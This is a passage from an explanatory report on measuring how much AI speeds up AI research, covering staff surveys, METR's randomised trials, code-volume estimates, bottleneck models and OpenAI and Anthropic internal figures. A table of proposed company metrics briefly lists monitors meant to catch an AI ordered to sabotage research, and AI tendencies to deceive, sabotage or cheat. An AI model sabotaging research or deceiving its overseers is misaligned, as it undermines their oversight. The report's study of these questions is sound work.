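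At first Anthropic published almost no details of the survey. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) later gave more, describing a March poll of 130 employees from the company's research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

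The system card also gives reasons why progress had not sped up as much as productivity. In the first weeks of internal use, several employees claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind. Some apparent discoveries turned out to be careful execution of an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic warned that it had followed up only on positive claims, which biases the sample.

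The two sides also disagreed about what the timing implied. Anthropic's capability scores had been rising faster before Mythos Preview, and the company attributed this to human research. It added that even if AI had been responsible, it would have been earlier models, because Mythos Preview had not yet helped to build a successor. Greenblatt thinks the opposite implication follows, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause more.

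Events since April count against parts of both positions. If staff had an uplift of about 12 by November, and AI caused all of the doubling that METR estimated, labour's exponent is between 0.37 and 0.44, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's estimate of what a doubling would require would then have been about three times too high. Progress was also faster than Greenblatt had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put it at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's report.

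Still, the November figures don't determine the exponent, because the pace of progress gives one equation with two unknowns, the uplift and the exponent. If staff overestimate their uplift and the true figure is 5.3, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 fits the doubling. Estimating the exponent therefore requires an independent measure of uplift.

### What eight times as much code implies

Records of work, such as the amount of code merged, might provide a measure of the gain in productivity from AI. Merged code at Anthropic rose eightfold, starting in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. But Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

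Kwa converts this figure to an uplift of about 2.8 by applying a Cobb-Douglas function to a researcher's working day. The inputs are now code and all other work, such as thinking, planning and discussing results. Kwa assumes that coding took half of the day, so its exponent is 0.5 and the uplift is √8.

The result depends little on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers should move their time to other tasks as coding gets faster, so they would merge eight times as much code only if coding had become far faster. In one such case, coding is 23 times as fast and takes up only 17% of the day, which leaves much more time for everything else, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers should spend nearly all their time on it, so coding needs to be only about four times as fast, and the uplift is 3.07. This stability is partly luck,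 because the effect of substitutability nearly cancels out when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to the eightfold rise used here.

The estimate is more sensitive to what the code is worth. Kwa considers several reasons why eight times as much code might not be eight times as useful:

- AI may speed up routine code much more than important code. With plausible values, this lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.
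- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In an early METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle figure of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1.
- Researchers may produce code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. At METR, people have made tools for visualising the dependencies within a project, and redone a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.
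- People may write more code because they enjoy working with AI, even when something else would help the research more.

Kwa counters the second of these by noting that merged code per person jumped from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter. AI was probably writing most of the code by the start of that period, so a change from human to AI style can't explain most of the jump. The calculation also leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone and considers a figure below 2 unlikely.

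Critics give more weight to the problems with the code count, and two of these problems, even in moderate form, are together enough to overturn the conclusion. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and half of what remains after correcting for that has almost no research value, then eight times as much code amounts to only 2.7 times as much useful code, and the uplift is about 1.6. The count also includes anyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so some of the increase may have come from people who don't do research. Anthropic could settle much of this by measuring the length and usefulness of samples of its code from before and after the increase.

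Kwa guesses that a doubling will require an uplift of about 3.5, well below Greenblatt's 5.3, even though both use the exponent 0.55. Kwa's figure is lower because it is for doubling the speed of software research alone. Anthropic's threshold refers to overall progress, which would be only 1.67 times as fast after that doubling if software supplies two thirds of progress.

### Tasks that AI can't do

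With a Cobb-Douglas function, enough labour can make progress arbitrarily fast even on a fixed amount of computation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones uses a model in which the tasks that people still have to do can limit how fast progress gets.

In Jones's model, research consists of many tasks, and its overall speed is an average of their outputs. The kind of average determines how strong the bottlenecks are. If two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1 and one task's output grows without limit, their geometric average (Cobb-Douglas) also grows without limit, but their harmonic average never exceeds 2. An earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which Jones co-wrote, found that the harmonic average fitted the typical field best.

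Jones then assumes that a third of the research budget goes on machines and the rest on people. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would run at most 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law alone would give 1.5, but the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks. The ceiling rises steeply as AI takes over work that people do now:

| Share of current human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
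|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

AI therefore can't make research ten times as fast until it can do slightly more than half of what people do now, however well it does those tasks. Beyond that point, the more tasks AI can do, the less productive machines need to be to reach the same speed-up. If AI took over 60% of human tasks, machines would have to become about a hundred times as productive on average for research to go ten times as fast. At 80%, they would have to become only about ten times as productive.

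These numbers describe research in general. Jones expects much weaker limits in fields such as software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. AI research is partly like that but also needs experiments. If labour and experimental computation had equal weight and combined through a harmonic average, even an infinite uplift would only double the speed of software progress. Overall progress would run at most 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, and none of the uplifts in the earlier table of required uplifts would be enough.

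METR's estimate that progress has doubled, largely because of AI, is some evidence against such a strict limit. Jones's typical value also comes from studying how people in a team combine their work, which may be a poor guide to how researchers combine with computers. A milder bottleneck could still appear later. Greenblatt expects the Cobb-Douglas formula to be roughly right for increases below about thirtyfold and is less sure about larger ones, such as the uplift of 39 in the table.

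Jones proposes measuring the bottlenecks directly by dividing a project into tasks, finding out which ones AI can do more cheaply than people, and then varying the effort on each task to see how the result changes. PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to reproduce published machine-learning papers, already divides 20 papers into 8,316 tasks that can be marked separately. It tests reproduction, though, and choosing which idea to pursue may be harder to automate.

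### What does "without AI" mean?

All of these calculations compare a company that uses AI with one that doesn't, and that comparison gets harder as the company reorganises its work. Employees take on projects because AI reduces the work involved, and they lose practice at doing things by hand. If the company suddenly lost access to the models, its research might run far slower than at a similar company that had never used them and had hired and planned accordingly.

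At Anthropic, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. If Claude took the whole month, it was nearly fifty times faster. But nobody would have spent four years on these fixes, so the work was probably worth much less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time.

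Greenblatt tries to avoid this problem by asking about value. If everyone at the company had to give up AI but could work X times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, how large would X have to be for the company to be as productive as it is with AI? This question allows for employees choosing different projects with and without AI. Asking how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI assumes the same projects, and usually gives a higher number. The share of code that AI writes is even harder to convert into an uplift, because people may spend much of their time preparing and checking the work.

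The same reorganisation makes experiments less informative. In a trial that assigned tasks to be done with or without AI, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The remaining tasks were probably the ones AI helped with least.

The reference period also matters. Anthropic's survey compared current work with work done without AI, whereas a comparison with last year's pace uses a baseline that already includes help from AI. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. If that was also the uplift at an AI company in the reference period, doubling its pace would require an uplift of about 8 to 12 relative to no AI, instead of 6 to 9. Anthropic's threshold avoids this problem by using the fastest sustained progress from before AI contributed much.

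Computation also complicates the comparison. AI agents use machines that could otherwise run experiments. If they took up a fifth of a company's research computation and labour's exponent were 0.5, the multiplier would be about a tenth lower than the uplift alone implies. Growth in total computation doesn't count towards the multiplier. In an example from Kwa, research computation grows eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. Research effort is then about five times as high, but AI's help accounts for only a factor of 2.

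Answers depend heavily on what people take "without AI" to mean, so Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who know exactly which kind of uplift the question is about than from a representative sample of staff. Greenblatt would also prefer an outside organisation to ask the questions in the same words at every company.

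## How much faster do researchers work with AI?

There are two direct ways to measure how much AI speeds up researchers. In a randomised trial, investigators randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI and compare how long they take. In a survey, people estimate how much less they would get done without AI. METR has used both methods, and the results look contradictory. AI slowed down the developers in its 2025 trial, but the median respondent to its 2026 survey reported working three times as fast with AI.

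Better models explain some of this difference. But people also misjudge their own speed, trials miss the tasks where AI helps most, and hours saved are not the same as extra value.

### METR's 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested AI tools available from February to June 2025. Developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current tools. The trial still matters because METR knows of no other study that compared people's own estimates with measured times for the same work.

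The 16 participants were experienced open-source developers. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided for each task whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

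Listing the tasks before the coin flip avoided a problem with earlier field studies, which had counted lines of code or completed changes. AI can raise those counts by writing longer code or splitting a job into smaller pieces, even if no more work gets done.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Nearly everyone had expected the opposite:

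| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting the result | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting the result | −38% |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured times | +19% |

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and their estimate of it barely changed after they had done the work.

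Becker and colleagues watched screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown: overoptimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. They thought AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

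The developers timed their own work, so even the trial relied on self-reports. But recording how long a task took is much easier than imagining how long it would have taken under other conditions. The size of the slowdown also depends on a statistical correction. Before the correction, the difference was 34%, partly because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder.

A 20% cut in time would have made the developers 1.25 times as fast. They were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. There is no good reason to expect Anthropic's staff to make the same proportional error, but if they did, a reported uplift of 4 would really be about 2.7. Only 44% of the trial's developers had used Cursor before, and people with a year's experience of coding agents may judge the effect on their speed more accurately, or less accurately as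 they forget what working without AI was like.

### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on a wider range of projects. The data cover more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. By these estimates, the two groups worked about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast with AI, but both intervals include no effect.

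METR (2026) thinks the true speedup was probably larger and considers the data very weak evidence of its size. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. The developers with the highest expectations of AI were therefore missing from the results.

The developers who took part could choose which tasks to submit. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others submitted tasks and then left them unfinished when the coin flip assigned them to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of these tasks.

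Suppose ten tasks each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts the time by 5% on the first seven and by 90% on the other three. AI saves about 30% of the time overall, but if the developer submits only the first seven tasks, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

METR notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias. But the missing developers are probably the heaviest AI users, and in that respect the most like researchers at AI companies.

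Coding agents also made it hard to measure how long a task takes. Suppose a developer runs three agents on three tasks, switching between them for two hours until all three are finished. If each task would have taken two hours by hand, the developer has done six hours of work in two, but will appear to have saved no time if they record two hours for each task. Recording only the minutes of attention given to each task would fix this, but few people can track that while switching between agents. Some participants told METR that they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran and found it hard to report their time.

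### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent estimated that their tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI. METR asked about value in several ways, such as how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, or how many copies of the respondent the team would have needed if none of them had AI. The median answers implied that AI made respondents' work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

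On one of the value questions, respondents also gave estimates for a year earlier and a year later. The medians were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. Respondents therefore thought their uplift had grown by about 54% in the past year and expected only 25% growth in the next. They were not predicting compounding growth, though most of them did not work on frontier AI and had no special knowledge of future developments.

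The survey's answer for March 2025 was 1.3, and METR's first trial was running that month. The developers in that trial believed in a similar effect, but AI had slowed them down rather than sped them up. The survey covered many other kinds of work, so 1.3 may still be right for its respondents, but people's confidence in such a number is poor evidence that it is correct.

METR found other reasons for caution. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly the same answer but did not. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR also examined seven respondents who answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both were overstating their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions did not match what agents could do. A fifth seemed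 to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The other two gave too little information to judge.

METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They know about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for the tendency to overestimate such gains, which would make their answers the most accurate. METR leans weakly towards this explanation. But its staff may have overcorrected, or their work may offer fewer chances to benefit from AI.

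Surveys have generally produced higher estimates than field experiments, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Apart from METR's trials, most of the experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when AI could do much more by itself.

### Why hours saved overstate value

When AI makes some tasks much faster, people do more of them. The time AI saves therefore depends on whether it is measured on the tasks people did before they had AI or the tasks they do now. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes.

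Suppose an engineer works eight hours a day and takes one hour to write a document and five to make a code change. The engineer splits the day evenly between them, writing four documents and completing 0.8 of a code change. AI then cuts a code change to one hour, so the engineer now produces four of each a day. The old day's work would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of 8, a speedup of 1.67 times. The new day's work would take 24 hours without AI instead of 8, a speedup of 3 times.

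Neither number is the gain in value, which depends on how useful the extra code changes are. METR assumes for illustration that value is the square root of documents multiplied by code changes. Value then rises by a factor of 2.24. The gap is narrower when AI's effect is smaller, as in a second case where a code change takes one hour without AI and half an hour with it:

| Measure of uplift | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
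|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old mix of tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Value of a day's work | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Speed on the new mix of tasks | 1.5 | 3 |

The gain in value always falls between the two speeds if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce the most value. If they misjudge how much AI helps, or choose tasks because AI makes them fun, the gain may be lower than either speed.

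METR staff use the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. One such task can account for most of an estimated speedup. In an example from METR's survey report, an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without it. But the academic has gained nothing if the website is worth no more than four hours of ordinary work.

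Cadillac tasks can still have some value, and Kwa suggests a way to set a lower bound on it. A sensible researcher will spend an hour on such a task only if that hour is worth at least as much as an hour of ordinary work. If AI makes the task 25 times as fast, an hour of doing it by hand must then be worth at least one twenty-fifth as much as an hour of ordinary work. Because this bound is so low, a large saving of time is compatible with a small gain in value.

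Records of actual work have the same problem. METR (2026) analysed January 2026 transcripts from seven of its technical staff who used the coding agent Claude Code, and estimated that the agent sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The analyst treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the staff's true speedup, which was probably much lower. The transcripts include only work that people chose to do with the agent, whereas METR's second trial was missing much of that work, so the two estimates err in opposite directions.

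### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has asked its staff about their productivity several times. The table shows percentage gains as multipliers, so a gain of 100% appears as 2.

| Survey | Who answered | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 on average |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 technical staff, mostly heavy users | median 2, mean 3.2 |
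| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 technical staff in a wider range of roles | median 2, mean 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 130 members of research teams | about 4 |

In the August survey, staff estimated that they had been only 1.2 times as productive with AI a year earlier. They also told Anthropic (2025) that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. Their examples included interactive data dashboards and small code fixes, many of which could easily be Cadillac tasks.

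Anthropic acknowledged METR's first trial but argued that its staff had learned to give Claude suitable work. The conditions that slowed METR's developers, such as large projects they already knew well, resembled the work Anthropic's staff said they kept for themselves. This reply is only partly reasonable, because METR's developers were also free to do a task without AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help, and they still lost time. They were choosing badly, and Anthropic's argument holds only if its staff choose much better.

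The uplift figures in the table rise over time, but they aren't directly comparable because Anthropic surveyed different kinds of users. For Claude Opus 4.5, it recruited mainly from its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, who spent over two hours testing the model on their own research. For Opus 4.6, it deliberately included people who used Claude less. The median stayed at 2, which could mean either that the new model added little or that it helped lighter users as much as the old one had helped heavy users. The sample changed again before the figure doubled to 4. The table therefore can't show whether uplift is accelerating, even if every respondent's estimate was accurate.

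The answers to other questions changed when Anthropic checked them. It asked the same 16 people whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Five said this was likely or already possible. Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic spoke to all five. Each either had been thinking of an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do it. It describes no similar conversations with the 11 who had said no, so any mistakes in their answers would have gone uncorrected.

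For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question and did not follow up. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the supporting software. Staff can therefore report a large uplift from a model even when few of them think it could replace a junior colleague.

In May 2026 METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which had used a staff survey to argue that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way because the sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse. It also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions and to its counting one missing answer as a no. METR had found in its own research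 that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which Anthropic had not accounted for in its argument.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in an important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone.

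The later poll on Mythos Preview had a much larger sample. It asked only about projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude many Cadillac tasks if respondents kept the distinction in mind. But the poll doesn't correct for the tendency to overestimate AI's help, and employees of an AI company may be especially inclined to think well of its product.

### Designing a better measurement

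Trials are expensive, and they set research back more as AI improves. The developers in METR's first trial worked for roughly 490 hours, which comes to about $74,000 in pay at $150 an hour. An AI company's main loss would be research. Suppose a company took AI away from 50 researchers for a month. With an uplift of 4, each would do a quarter of their usual work, and the company would lose the equivalent of about 37 researchers for that month. With an uplift of 12, it would lose about 46. Few companies racing to build better models would accept that.

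METR has considered several changes to the design of its trials, and each has a drawback:

- Shorter and more intensive trials with higher pay would make people more willing to work without AI, but would leave out long projects.
- Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop people from holding some back, but the tasks would no longer be their own work.
- Assigning each person to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it would also stop people from choosing tasks to suit the trial. But people who dislike working without AI would be even less willing to join, and the result would be less precise for the same number of participants.

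A trial could take away only the newest model and leave people with the previous one. This would disrupt their work much less than taking away all AI, because the older model can still do much of it. It would also be more useful for detecting compounding, because it would measure how much each new model adds to the uplift from the last. However, combining a long series of such results would be risky because the errors would multiply.

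Surveys can also improve. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, surveying enough people, and including managers or staff who study productivity, because they may be less biased than the people doing the work. It would like to survey the same people repeatedly and compare their forecasts with what they later report. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wants companies to publish the exact question and say how long people spent answering it.

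Another idea is to give survey answers real consequences. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR puts little weight on this, partly because employers receive most of the benefit of extra productivity. In a future survey, METR might take AI tools away from some respondents for a month, with a probability they know in advance. It might also ask employers what they would need in return for losing the tools.

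The best use of an expensive trial may be to measure the error in cheaper surveys. A company could randomly assign a few dozen researchers to work with or without AI for several weeks, then have managers judge the value of the work without knowing who had used AI. It would also ask the same researchers to estimate how much AI increases the value of their work. The company could then use the difference between these estimates and the trial's result to correct its regular surveys, although it would need to repeat the trial as its models and working habits changed.

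## What do AI companies' internal records show?

AI companies can track things outsiders can't see, such as how long their agents run, how much code their staff merge and which experiments lead to a change in a finished model. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. Unlike surveys, internal records don't depend on how well people judge their own speed. But most of the published figures measure activity, which can increase a lot even if research speeds up only a little.

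### What companies could count

In March 2026 Chan and colleagues, most of them from the research institute GovAI, proposed fourteen metrics that companies could track:

| Purpose | Metric | What the company would record |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI do the research? | Tests of research skill | AI's success at tasks such as reproducing papers and choosing ideas to test |
| | Comparisons with people | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks |
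| How much does it do? | Staff surveys | Reported use and time saved, by type of task |
| | Major decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run |
| | Researcher time | Hours spent on each activity |
| | Headcount and performance | Number and seniority of researchers, and how much their output varies |
| | Distribution of computation | Split between training, experiments, internal AI use and customers |
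| | Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of research spending |
| | Permission lists | Actions AI may take, and the human approval each one needs |
| Is progress faster? | Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given score |
| Can people still oversee it? | Tests of oversight | How often monitors catch an AI that has orders to sabotage research |
| | Tests of misalignment | AI's tendency to deceive, sabotage or cheat |
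| | Defects | Share of AI's work with faults, by type of human review |
| | Subversion incidents | AI's attempts to undermine real research |

Only compute efficiency measures progress directly, and it can't separate AI's help from other causes. Chan and colleagues think four other metrics could also provide evidence about progress: tests of research skill, comparisons with people, staff surveys, and headcount and performance. Researcher time, the distribution of computation and the capital share mainly show how much of the work AI does.

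Chan and colleagues propose surveying staff about each type of task separately. A researcher might report large gains on data analysis and none on designing experiments, which would show where the work still depends on people. But once AI fully automates a task, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their answers, so the survey could miss the largest gains.

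Software could record researchers' time by classifying the activity on their screens. If researchers spend fewer hours writing code and more hours prompting AI and checking its output, that is strong evidence of automation. The software would not capture any thinking done away from the computer, and staff may object to the loss of privacy. Time records could also help locate bottlenecks, because an activity that takes a growing share of researchers' time may be one that AI speeds up very little.

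A fall in headcount would suggest that a few researchers with AI can do what used to take many, but it might not happen until very late. While some tasks still need people, AI can make each person more valuable, so a company may keep hiring. Toner and colleagues add that a company could sideline its staff before it changes whom it hires or fires. Headcount also depends on funding, so layoffs in a downturn could look like automation.

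Companies already track computation closely to plan their work and control costs. The most useful comparison is between the computation used to run models for a company's own staff and for its customers. If both grow at the same rate, the company may just be getting bigger. If internal use grows faster, staff are probably delegating more of their work to models. But customer demand also affects the comparison, and a more efficient model can do the same internal work with less computation.

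The capital share is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because it can rise even when AI does no more of the research than before. Suppose a company spends $6 billion a year on computation for research and $2 billion on staff and other research costs, so its capital share is 75%. If it triples its spending on computation to train a larger model, the share rises to 90%. The distribution of computation would help, because it separates spending on training from spending on AI agents.

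### OpenAI's figures for September 2026

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. OpenAI reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth were each using more than $7,000. Over 220 working days, this would come to about $130,000 and $1.5 million per person. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

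Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 hours for every hour of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure includes the time of agents that other agents start. It measures running time rather than output, so it rises if two agents duplicate each other's work and falls if a faster model finishes the same job sooner.

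If an hour of an agent's work were worth as much as an hour of a researcher's, OpenAI would have 4.1 times as much research labour as it has from people alone. With a labour exponent of 0.5, software research would then run about twice as fast. But the figure doesn't show how the value of an agent's hour compares with that of a researcher's.

OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per active experimenter in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. This number rose along with the use of agents, but OpenAI cautions that its available compute had also grown significantly. The effects of agents and compute are hard to separate. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them.

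OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how well agents did on the tasks researchers gave them, grouped by how long each task would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Over the previous six months, though, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. The count doesn't distinguish a ten-second correction from an hour spent fixing a failed task. The analysis also leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which may include much of the open-ended work.

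Some of the best evidence that agents were useful is that researchers asked people for help less often. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Fewer researchers came in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. Researchers ran more experiments over the same period, so agents were probably solving problems that colleagues used to help with.

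Total computation can stay the same while the research changes. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59%, but researchers' increased use of other models offset about 85% of the fall. Total computation for the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed hardly changed.

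### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

OpenAI sorted its agents' work with a list that Epoch AI published in June. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from a database of about 1,000 US jobs and the tasks they involve, which economists use to study automation. The database describes computing research too vaguely to track AI's progress in it. Epoch AI therefore listed more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing research, building code and datasets, running training and other systems, analysing results, and communicating. It rated current AI on each task from 0 to 5:

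| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0: not used | None |
| 1: marginal | Occasionally convenient, but doesn't change how people work |
| 2: assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3: collaborates | Does large parts under close human direction |
| 4: leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
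| 5: autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

OpenAI used the six groups to classify the text its agents produced. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. Every type of work had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny share of the text, but a plan takes far fewer words than a program, so this doesn't prove that AI has little influence on plans.

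Any percentage based on a list of tasks depends on how finely the list divides the work. Epoch AI split a task if AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times, and tried to divide tasks that need research judgement especially finely. Suppose AI leads three of ten tasks, or 30%. If someone splits one of the other seven into four, the share falls to 23%, even though the work itself hasn't changed.

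Epoch AI describes the list as a first attempt and the ratings as quite subjective. It also expects the tasks to change. For example, AI researchers might not need to write memos for one another, and future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic used the same scale to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three measurements for the public, alongside the oversight of agents and the allocation of computation.

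The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic rated AI's contribution to its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, then grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did the work in each category and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. More than 90% of the work was rated at least "collaborates", but none was rated "autonomous".

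Claude is therefore assessing its own contribution. Even a fair judge would have trouble assessing work that leaves little written record, such as thinking about a problem or discussing it over lunch. The records also include tasks that staff took on only because Claude made them easy.

The rise since February may exaggerate how quickly Claude's contribution grew. A task counts only after it passes from "collaborates" to "leads", so a modest improvement in the model can add many tasks at once if they were already close to that threshold.

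The 26% also leaves out the work that may matter most, the 64% where Claude only collaborates. If the percentages correspond to shares of people's time, reducing the time for the 26% to zero and changing nothing else would make research 1.35 times as fast. Also doubling the speed of the 64% would make it 2.4 times as fast.

### Ninety per cent of the code

In its August risk report, Anthropic said Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company also said that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace.

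Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in October in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Anthropic also reported that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The company's figure for the second quarter was only eight times the 2021–2024 level, so either output rose sharply within months or the two figures measure different things.

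The 45-fold increase in code is harder to convert into a productivity gain. The earlier calculations by Kwa at METR gave an uplift of 2.75 to 3.07 for an eightfold increase, depending on how easily code can replace other work. Under the same assumptions, a 45-fold increase implies an uplift of about 3.7 to 16, before any correction for wordy or unimportant code.

The share of code that AI writes has a similar problem. In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code with very little value. Some of the extra work is useful but minor. Anthropic found that 8.6% of tasks in its coding tool were small fixes that staff said they would usually put off.

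### Why more activity may bring little progress

An improvement counts as progress only once it has passed through every step of the research and into a large training run. The invented company below uses AI to produce eight times as much code:

| Step | Per month before AI | Per month with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas turned into code | 40 | 320 | 8 times |
| Experiments completed | 40 | 100 | 2.5 times |
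| Results checked by a person | 40 | 60 | 1.5 times |
| Improvements added to the final training run | 4 | 5 | 1.25 times |

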